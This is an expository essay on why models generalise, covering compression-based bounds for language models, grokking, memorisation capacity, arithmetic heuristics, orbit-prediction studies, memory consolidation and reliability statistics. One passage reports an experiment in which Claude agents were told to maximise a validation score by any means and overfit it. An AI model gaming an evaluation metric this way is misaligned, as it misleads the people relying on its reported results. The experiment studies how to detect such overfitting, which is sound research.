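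In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues tested how much such a guarantee depends on regularities in the data. They trained some language models on text with the tokens in each passage shuffled. For these models, the guarantee on predicting the exact next token was no better than random guessing. The guarantee on having the right token among the model's top 100 guesses was weaker than for normal text but still better than guessing. Shuffling destroys word order but keeps the same words together in each passage, so a passage about cooking still contains words about cooking.

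### Networks with billions of parameters

Large neural networks seem to contradict this argument. Many predict new cases well even though they have enough parameters to fit randomly assigned labels. A network with 124 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes about 2 billion bits. By the formula above, it would need nearly 700 million independent cases before the limit on its gap fell below 1.

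The space a model's parameters take up is only an upper limit on its description length. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of parameters, trained from a random start on only a few examples. Its parameters look patternless, so ordinary compression would hardly shrink them. Yet a short message containing only the training program, the seed of the random number generator and the few examples is enough to rebuild the network exactly.

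PAC-Bayes theory extends the argument to models whose parameters need not be exact. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the error is close to the stated value.) Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution P over all models, called the prior. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, concentrated on models that fit well. In the limit on the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q replaces the term B ln 2, and the confidence term grows slightly. The divergence measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. If Q puts all its probability on a single model and P gives that model probability 1/2ᴮ, the divergence is B ln 2 again.

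A broad Q takes fewer bits to specify. Suppose each ten-bit number in the forecaster's formula could take any of 64 neighbouring values without harming the forecasts. She then needs only four bits to say which of 16 groups the value lies in. The 80 numbers take 320 bits instead of 800, and the limit on the gap falls from 0.12 to about 0.08. The guarantee now covers the average error of formulas drawn at random from Q, not the error of any particular one.

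For a long time, such limits were too loose to be useful for neural networks. Researchers call a bound "vacuous" if it allows performance no better than guessing. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 by searching for the Q that made it as tight as possible. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) then gave non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on over a million photographs and compressed with standard tools. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight". For the bound to be sharp, a network with 90% accuracy in training and 70% in testing would have to be compressed to about 30 kibibytes, a tenth of the compressed size achieved. With a description of that size and 1.2 million photographs, the formula above allows a gap of 0.27 between training and test accuracy, not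 far above the actual 0.20.

Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random mapping converted into changes to the network's parameters. Those few numbers were therefore enough to describe the model. Treating whole documents as the independent cases, they guaranteed that the 124-million-parameter version would get at most 96.41% of next tokens wrong, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. When a prediction counted as wrong only if the correct token was not among the top 100 guesses, the bound was 58.34%, compared with 99.80% for random guessing.

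The compressed network that had this guarantee was a poor model. It needed 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. But versions with up to 849 million parameters had bounds about as good as the smallest one's, or slightly better, which would be impossible if the number of parameters determined the gap. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended the method to models of up to 70 billion parameters by treating tokens, not documents, as the cases.

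More recent bounds come much closer to actual performance. Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and improved it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions with checkable solutions. They trained a teacher with many adjustable numbers, then distilled it into a student whose changes from the original model were determined by only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Encoding the update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. This total excludes the original model because it is part of the code that sender and receiver share in advance.

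In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. For mathematics, with an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 training questions, the formula above gives a gap of 0.077. The rest of the margin arises because the model's answers are partly random and because Zhu and colleagues estimated its training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 questions.

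This result holds only if the original model is independent of the training questions, because otherwise the code was not fixed before the data. The mathematics set includes problems from public competitions, so some of them may well have been in Qwen's training text. The guarantee also covers only new questions from the same source as the training questions, as Zhu and colleagues state.

### Measuring description length during training

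Prequential coding is another way to estimate how much a network has learnt, without compressing its parameters. Alice again wants to send Bob the outcomes for inputs that he already has. Both start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. Alice encodes a first block of outcomes using the untrained network's probabilities. Bob decodes it, and both train their networks on it, so the two copies stay identical. Alice then encodes the next block with the improved network, and so on. At the end, Bob has the data and the trained network, although Alice never sent any parameters.

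The total length therefore includes the extra bits needed because the forecaster has to learn the model along the way. Suppose a year of demand levels takes 520 bits when the forecaster encodes each month with a model fitted to the months before it, and 450 bits with the model fitted to the whole year. The difference of 70 bits is called the regret, and it has the same role as L(H) in the two-part code.

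Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. The code for those parameters must give short codewords to the results that the training method often produces. They then tested whether regret tracks the generalisation gap in networks that classify small photographs. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, varying the depth, batch size, penalty on large parameters and random seed. Each of several repetitions used a different sample of 15,000 images. They also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In each case they split the training images into up to 40 blocks of increasing size and calculated the regret from the losses on successive blocks.

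On CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, both for the gap in loss and for the gap in classification errors. The best of six earlier measures reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for errors. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and the gap was also above 0.9. A correlation of 0.92 means that a straight line fitted to regret accounts for about 85% of the variation in the gap among these networks. Someone choosing between similar networks without spare test data could therefore use regret to predict which will lose the most accuracy on new images.

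This result is weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation. Regret compares a network's loss on images it has not yet trained on with its final loss on the training images, and the generalisation gap compares its loss on test images with its loss on training images. These quantities are so similar that they would probably correlate strongly even if description length played no part. Yang and colleagues also left out CIFAR-10 networks with a training accuracy of 85% or less. On CIFAR-100, three networks that had barely learnt their training data had negative regret, which cannot be a description length because lengths are never negative. Nobody can check directly whether one condition of the theorem holds for real networks.

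The correlation does not give a numerical guarantee either, nor does the bound that Yang and colleagues derive from regret. The bound rules out a result only if a random split of the images into training and test sets would produce it with a probability below some threshold. Because the bound includes the information needed to state which images were in the training set, this threshold is smaller than one divided by the number of possible splits. No possible result is that improbable, so the bound never rules out a test error of 100%.

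Qiu and colleagues call regret a non-rigorous estimate of a model's size, because nobody can rebuild a network from that number of bits alone. Their own method is a true code for the network. Sender and receiver hold identical copies of a student network and a random number generator. The student generates numbered candidate passages of text. A teacher network trained on real data selects one so that the selected passages follow the teacher's probabilities, and the sender transmits only its number. Both copies of the student train on the passage, and the process repeats. Where student and teacher agree, an early candidate is enough and its number is short, so the code grows only where the student has something to learn. Sending a network this way would take far too long, but the length of the message is easy to calculate.

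For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the code takes roughly one bit per parameter. That is about 0.05 bits per training token, close to the 0.044 bits per town-day for the forecaster's formula, although the bound for text has a different form because successive tokens are not independent. The resulting guarantees for models with billions of parameters are the best so far. They are better than bounds based on storing every parameter in four bits, even when Qiu and colleagues calculated those bounds as if rounding the parameters did no harm.

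Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss, although part of this advantage comes from the extra computation larger models use in encoding and decoding. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling but its description grew. The guarantee was best after about one pass, as we would expect if later passes mostly added memorised detail. The guarantee covers only the student, not a model trained directly on real data.

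### Can a fresh agent reproduce the result from a few words?

Description length is unnecessary when fresh test data are available. Zhu and colleagues show that the term for it disappears when the data played no part in choosing the model. For the forecaster, a fresh year of data would reduce the limit on the gap to 0.01. In practice, researchers use the same test sets for years and let each result guide the next experiment. Studies that collected new test images, or compared rankings in more than 100 machine-learning competitions, found little of the overfitting to test-set peculiarities that this reuse should eventually cause.

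In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether description length explains why. They used AI agents as researchers because an agent, unlike a person, can restart with no memory of earlier work. All the agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus. An "explorer" ran up to several hundred experiments on a task, and after each one received its score on a validation set (data set aside for comparing models). A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a very short prompt. A fresh "reproducer" then trained a model using only this prompt and the training data. Anything the explorer had learnt from the validation set could therefore reach the reproducer only through the prompt.

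The eight data sets covered census records, simulated gene activity, film reviews, two collections of photographs, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The explorers reached a new best score 41 times. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of that score, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases, and 64-token prompts did no better. The three failures were on photographs. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first result, so the prompts passed on what the explorers had discovered.

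For one language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual settings, Bertran and colleagues shortened the prompt further and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance held up in prompts as short as 16 tokens. It fell sharply at eight tokens, because the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network's design.

Even 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The limit on the gap is then 0.06 for the census task, which has 50,000 validation cases, but 0.19 for the smaller photograph task, which has 5,000. Bertran and colleagues call this limit loose because the prompts use only a small part of the vocabulary. The limit applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

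The requirement to fix the code before seeing the data also applies here. The prompts can be so short because both agents know a great deal about machine learning, and this shared knowledge acts as the code. Several of the data sets are public, so Claude's training data may have included some of the validation data. If it did, the code was not fixed in advance. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers needed many experiments to reach their best models and that very short prompts failed, neither of which we would expect if Claude had memorised the answers. They accept that data collected after Claude's training would be a better test.

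They also limited what the explorer could learn by replacing the score after each experiment with a single bit showing whether the new model was the best so far. On all eight data sets, the explorer did as well as with full scores, or slightly better. This version gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 experiments, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, so a 24-bit description is enough to identify one. On the five classification tasks, a refined version of the formula put the true accuracy within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of the validation score. On separate held-out data, the actual differences were between 0 and 1.9 points.

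Finally, Bertran and colleagues made the explorers overfit on purpose. They gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, and for several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. In 38 of 102 cases, the explorer's validation score was more than 10% better than its score on held-out data. Reproducers with prompts of 128 tokens failed to match the explorer in all 38, and in only 6 of the other 64. The theory predicts this result, but the test was easy because most of the explorers had trained on the validation examples, which the reproducers did not have. Overfitting would be harder to detect if it came from months of small choices, each of which slightly improved the score on the same test set.

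## Do neural networks and brains really form general models?

The limits on the generalisation gap apply to any short model that fits the data, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. A large network could instead memorise its training data as a list of unrelated facts. If it predicts new cases well, something about it or its training must favour shared patterns.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of this research, describes two likely causes. First, a network with randomly chosen parameters is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Second, networks learn shared patterns faster. Training adjusts the parameters a little after each batch of examples, and a pattern that helps with thousands of examples gets far more of these adjustments than a fact about one. If the forecaster trained a network on all 50 towns,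 every cold day in any of them would strengthen what the network had learnt about cold weather.

### Grokking: from memorising to a general method

In some small artificial tasks, researchers can watch a network change from memorising answers to using a general method, which is called grokking. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers often use a "clock" with 113 hours, on which 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and storing all the answers in a table takes about 87,000 bits, far more than the rule, which fits on one line.

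The network trains on only some of the sums. It soon answers all of these correctly but does poorly on the rest. If training continues, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises to 100% much later. Researchers who analysed such networks found that they had learnt a method based on trigonometry. The network in effect turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so totals above 113 wrap around the circle.

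Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that already answers every training example correctly should go on to learn a different method. Their explanation relies on weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. With this penalty, training minimises

L = L_data + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_data is the error on the training examples, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles a description length, because some codes give parameters near zero shorter codewords and make large ones longer in proportion to their squares.

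Even when every answer is correct, L_data still falls if the network becomes more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both answer the training examples correctly, one by memorising the answers and the other by performing modular addition. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. The network memorises first only because the memorising circuit is quicker to learn.

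To test this reasoning, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. Training adjusted only how much each table contributed to the output. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the error on new cases fell late, as in grokking. The error never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell right away when both tables were equally quick to learn.

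Each additional training example makes the memorising circuit less efficient, because it has one more answer to store. The general circuit handles the new example without any change. There should therefore be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient, and above which the general circuit is more efficient. The forecaster's storage has a similar threshold, between one town and two.

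Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of this account with small Transformers. To test the first, about efficiency, they trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. For a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, but the trigonometric networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting point.

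They also made two predictions about what they call "ungrokking". They took networks that had learnt the general method and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. Below a certain subset size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero. As predicted, the fall was sharp, and the subset size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The general method was still correct for every remaining example, but with so few examples it was no longer more efficient than memorising.

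The fourth prediction was that training on close to the critical number of examples might produce an even mixture of the two circuits. In at least 6 of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, accuracy on new sums rose late and stopped at an intermediate level. This is the weakest of the four results because the account allows such mixtures but does not require them.

### What later studies confirmed and disputed

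The main difficulty for this explanation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may itself favour efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learnt modular arithmetic without weight decay while their parameters kept growing, and concludes that grokking does not require parameters to shrink. This does not rule out efficiency as a necessary cause, because efficiency compares confidence with parameter size and can rise while both grow.

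*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had learnt to generalise lost the ability after very long training without weight decay, although their training examples had not changed. This is harder to explain with the efficiency account, which predicts such a loss only when the training set shrinks.

Other work supports a central role for weight decay when it is used. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that even ridge regression, a much simpler statistical method, can generalise late with weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a given task and strength of weight decay, networks grokked when the overall size of their parameters had fallen to nearly the same value. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the time to grokking varied sevenfold, but this value varied by less than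 1%.

The penalty can also be too strong. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with only 12,000 parameters to add numbers on a ten-hour clock. Without weight decay, 20% of them grokked. With weight decay of 0.1, 90% did. At 1.0, none did, because the penalty prevented them from learning anything. Whether a network finds the general rule depends on how it is trained as well as on the task.

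Whether a network memorises first also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers on modular division. Many of the smaller networks learnt the general method with no delay, although they had ample room to memorise all the answers. The networks that memorised first were the larger ones.

Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each size of network took to learn division and how long it took to memorise the same quantity of random answers. The time to memorise depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill, and was roughly

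12 × e^(11f)

passes through the data. That is about 36 passes when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 2,900 when they fill half. A larger network has more room, so f is smaller and it memorises sooner. Larger networks also learnt division faster, but the gain was less steep, so above a certain size memorising came first.

Across ten versions of the task, the network size at which the two times crossed closely predicted how the versions ranked by the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.99), although grokking began in networks about a third smaller than the crossing point. The race also explains why shared patterns are not always faster to learn, despite the overview's claim. A large network with few examples can memorise them before it finds what they share.

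All these tasks have an exact rule and no noise. Varma and colleagues point out that the change is sudden only if there is nothing between memorising and learning the full rule. Language, by contrast, involves many skills, each of which could be partly learnt.

### How much can a language model memorise?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models by training them on data with nothing to generalise from. Each passage was a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a passage takes 704 bits, and no pattern can shorten it. After training, they calculated how many bits the passages would take in a code based on the model's predictions. Any saving had to come from information stored in the model.

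As they added passages, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. For GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 of the random passages. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the dates of the forecaster's 50 fairs, which take 426 bits, would fill about 118 parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored no additional information about the passages.

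Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. Song and Ye found 0.785 bits in their small networks. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for one adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. It treats its estimates as lower bounds because training was short. Morris and colleagues also call their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to store the data. The number therefore depends on both the type of model and the training procedure.

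Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ordinary text, which has patterns that a model can generalise from. With small training sets, the models memorised individual passages. Their predictions of new text got worse as the amount of data approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once the data exceeded it. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

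Morris and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could complete it exactly. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. With large ones, they completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so nearly all their correct completions came from general knowledge of the language. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data, and a model may still memorise a passage that occurs many times.

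In their abstract, Morris and colleagues call the start of generalisation "grokking", but their experiment differs from the one with modular addition. They compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking happens within a single training run on fixed data. Song and Ye's results show that a lack of capacity can't be the only cause of generalisation, because their small networks generalised while they still had spare capacity.

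Large language models, though, can store only a small fraction of their training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be nearly 200 times too large. The figure of 3.6 bits is extrapolated from much smaller models, but the gap is so wide that the model must rely mostly on shared patterns.

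Some memorising can still be useful. The overview gives the example of a penguin, which differs from other birds in many ways. A model that stores the penguin as an exception can keep a simple rule for other birds, just as the forecaster can keep a separate table for the ski resort. But memorising can also do harm. According to the overview, when researchers alter a well-known brainteaser to make the answer easy, language models often give the answer to the original.

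### Arithmetic with many partial rules

A model that can't memorise everything hasn't necessarily learned one general rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68: Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

To find which parts of the model affect its answers, they first ran a problem through it, replaced the activity of one part with that part's activity during a different problem, and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of its performance on an operation such as subtraction. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised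 the scores of answers in that range.

There are about 26,000 such subtractions with whole numbers up to 1,000, so this neuron does much more than store a single answer, but it is still far from a method for subtraction. Other neurons respond to different features, such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron's rule fits many possible answers, but the neurons' contributions add up, and the correct answer usually gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

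To check that the model uses these rules, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. The model still answered some problems correctly because several rules contribute to each answer. When they instead chose the neurons that should matter for a particular problem and switched off 25 in each layer, accuracy fell almost to zero.

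This kind of experiment gives good evidence about what causes an answer, because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the effect. But they defined the types of rule themselves, so they could have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models also had to answer in one step, so the results don't cover newer models that write out their working. They read a number such as 226 as a single token, which rules out the digit-by-digit method that children learn. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read digits separately might work differently.

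Unlike in grokking, no general method replaced the partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved during training and found the same mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The model gradually added more rules over the rest of training.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics has a well-known example of moving from good predictions to a more general model. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions from that. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

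In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would do the same. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learnt to predict the next position in solar systems outside its training data, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict forces. A small amount of data is compatible with many rules, so how a model fills in the rest shows which regularities it relies on. A model that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples. For the planets of our solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly.

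In a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the model's force predictions for five samples of simulated solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For comparison, they ran the same search on predictions from a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it found Newton's law in all five samples.

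The five formulas are weaker evidence about what the network contains, because a search for a formula will return something strange whenever the predictions are inaccurate, whatever the reason. The experiment shows that this network could not readily apply what it had learnt about orbits to forces, but not that it had stored five separate laws.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other times. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, and most of their predictions were poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so the experiment measured whether they would recognise it in unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models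 have since appeared.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network might learn only a partial model. Researchers trained networks on lists of moves, and nearly every next move the networks predicted was legal. When the researchers trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its original training had required.

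The networks had nevertheless learnt something reusable. When the task was changed to identifying which colour had more pieces on the board, a Transformer already trained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied directly in *From Kepler to Newton*, where they blamed the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learnt this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distance r that Newton's law requires.

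They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

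Liu and colleagues found these quantities with linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can compute a quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Their simulation was also simpler than the original, with one planet and one time step. The reply shows that design strongly affects what a network represents, but it doesn't show that their network would pass Vafa and colleagues' force test.

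The network with the longer history also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Fitting ellipses was a reasonable solution for its task, since every orbit in the training data was an ellipse. A few numbers describe any ellipse, so this is also a compact model that covers many cases. Newton's law would have been worth learning only if the training had included problems that ellipses can't solve.

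### How the brain might decide what to generalise

Brains also have to keep some details and extract general patterns from others. According to a long-standing theory, two systems do this together. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus reactivates its records, often during rest, and this replay trains the neocortex. Neuroscientists call this process systems consolidation.

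In the standard version of the theory, memories eventually move completely to the neocortex. But a growing number of experiments have found memories that continue to depend on the hippocampus. To explain this, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that the brain consolidates a memory only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions of new experiences.

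Sun and colleagues' mathematical model has three parts. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces outcomes from a fixed rule plus noise. A "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores each example after a single exposure. A "student" stands for the neocortex and learns gradually as the notebook replays the examples. They compared the student's average squared error on the stored examples with its average squared error on all the examples the teacher might produce.

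When there was no noise, more replay always improved both. When the rule was four times as strong as the noise, replay first reduced the error on new examples and then increased it, because the student began to learn the noise. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the rule, any replay made the student's predictions worse. The best policy was therefore to stop replay when further learning would harm prediction, and to leave the remaining details in the notebook. The brain could find this point by estimating how predictable an experience is, for example from how quickly the student learns at first.

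Replay helped most when the student had about as many adjustable connections as there were stored examples, but unlimited replay also did the most damage then. With barely enough connections to fit every example, the student has to make large changes to correct small errors. The damage resembles the rise in error that Morris and colleagues saw when the amount of text approached a language model's capacity.

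Sun and colleagues illustrate the theory with a girl's day at a lake. Fresh strawberries reliably taste sweet, so that pattern should move to the neocortex. Her father's shirt happened to be the same colour as the strawberries, and this coincidence should stay in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. Whether a relation should move depends on how reliable it is, not on whether a rule can shorten it. For example, no rule explains why Paris is the capital of France, but the neocortex should learn this fact because it stays the same. The same would apply to the forecaster's fairs if each town kept its date every year.

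The main evidence comes from memory loss after damage to the hippocampus. In some studies, recent memories suffer more than old ones. In others, both suffer equally, and in still others, neither does. If all memories gradually moved to the neocortex, the old ones should always survive better. The model of Sun and colleagues can produce all three patterns. In the model, recent memories suffer more if the experiences were predictable, and both suffer equally if they were unpredictable. Neither suffers if the neocortex had already learnt a great deal from similar experiences.

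This match is weak support, because nobody has measured how predictable the experiences in those studies were, and the theory can fit many results if that value is chosen afterwards. Sun and colleagues call the correspondence "intriguing but inconclusive" and ask for experiments that vary predictability. Their theory makes the distinctive prediction that frequent misinformation should consolidate less than rare but reliable information. They add that the prediction would fail if the brain used frequency as a rough guide to reliability.

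Other researchers have also proposed selective consolidation. In *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, a change moves into long-term memory only if it agrees with what short-term memory already holds, which favours patterns that experience reinforces repeatedly. This is a second theoretical model, so it adds a possible mechanism but no direct evidence that brains work this way.

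The roles of the hippocampus and neocortex may also be less distinct than they are in either model. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* cites studies in which people learnt, within minutes, the structure shared by several events, and others that link the hippocampus to this rapid learning. The hippocampus may therefore form some general models itself, as well as storing the experiences from which the neocortex learns.

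## Why does a long record of success suggest robustness?

Researchers who study grokking or arithmetic in language models can look inside a network to see what it has learnt. Most people who rely on a model can see only its record of successes and failures in use or in testing. They tend to trust a model that has worked for years more than a new one. Probability theory supports this preference as long as conditions stay the same, and lets us calculate how much evidence of reliability a record of a given length gives.

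Suppose the forecaster's formula has been used for 1,000 days without a serious failure, meaning a forecast so wrong that some households lose power. The chance of a serious failure tomorrow should be small, and should get smaller as the record grows, but 1,000 days without one don't show that the chance is zero.

### Laplace's rule

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem in the early nineteenth century. Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, putting each ball back, and getting a white ball every time. He then asked how likely the next ball was to be black.

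Let p be the chance of a success (a white ball, or a day without a serious failure). Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before there is any evidence. If we knew p, the chance of n successes in a row would be pⁿ. The average of pⁿ over all values of p is 1/(n+1), and the average of pⁿ⁺¹ is 1/(n+2). The chance that another success follows n successes is the ratio of these averages, (n+1)/(n+2), so the chance of a failure next time is

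1/(n+2).

This is one half before the first day, 1 in 12 after ten successful days and 1 in 1,002 after 1,000.

### How long will the run continue?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a similar question about software that runs continuously. They assumed that the software has a constant but unknown hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per unit time of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far. If we knew λ, the chance of running for a time t without failure would be e^(−λt).

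With no prior knowledge, they treated all values of λ as equally likely. A period t₀ without failure makes high rates less credible, because software with a high rate would probably have failed by then. The probability density of each rate becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over all rates gives

∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity.

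According to the formula, after 1,000 days without a serious failure, the chance of lasting another 100 days is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. The chance of lasting another 1,000 is 0.5, and the chance of lasting another 9,000 is 0.1.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their prior is rather unrealistic. Another prior, proportional to 1/√λ, gives more weight to low rates and changes the three chances to 0.95, 0.71 and 0.32. These still depend only on the ratio of the future period to the past one. With either prior, a record supports confident predictions for periods much shorter than itself, but not for periods much longer.

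### Why testing can't demonstrate a billion hours

The most often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. This is less extreme than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

By their formula, however, even a 50% chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours requires a past record of 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) without failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the test to 114 years, if the copies met different enough situations. After a more practical test of 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours is about one in a million.

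Classical statistics, which uses no prior, doesn't make the task easier. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/t₀ per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same confidence would therefore take about three billion hours without failure. The earlier limit for a model that makes no mistakes also gives about 3/t₀ when there is only one candidate model.

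When a test is short, nearly all the confidence in the software may have to come from prior knowledge, such as trust in the developers' methods. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to believe, after a test of 1,000 hours, that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 45.8% before the test, which raises it only to 50%.

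A good record of past projects seldom justifies such a strong belief. If a development method has produced five products and all were reliable enough, Laplace's rule gives a one in seven chance that the sixth won't be. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

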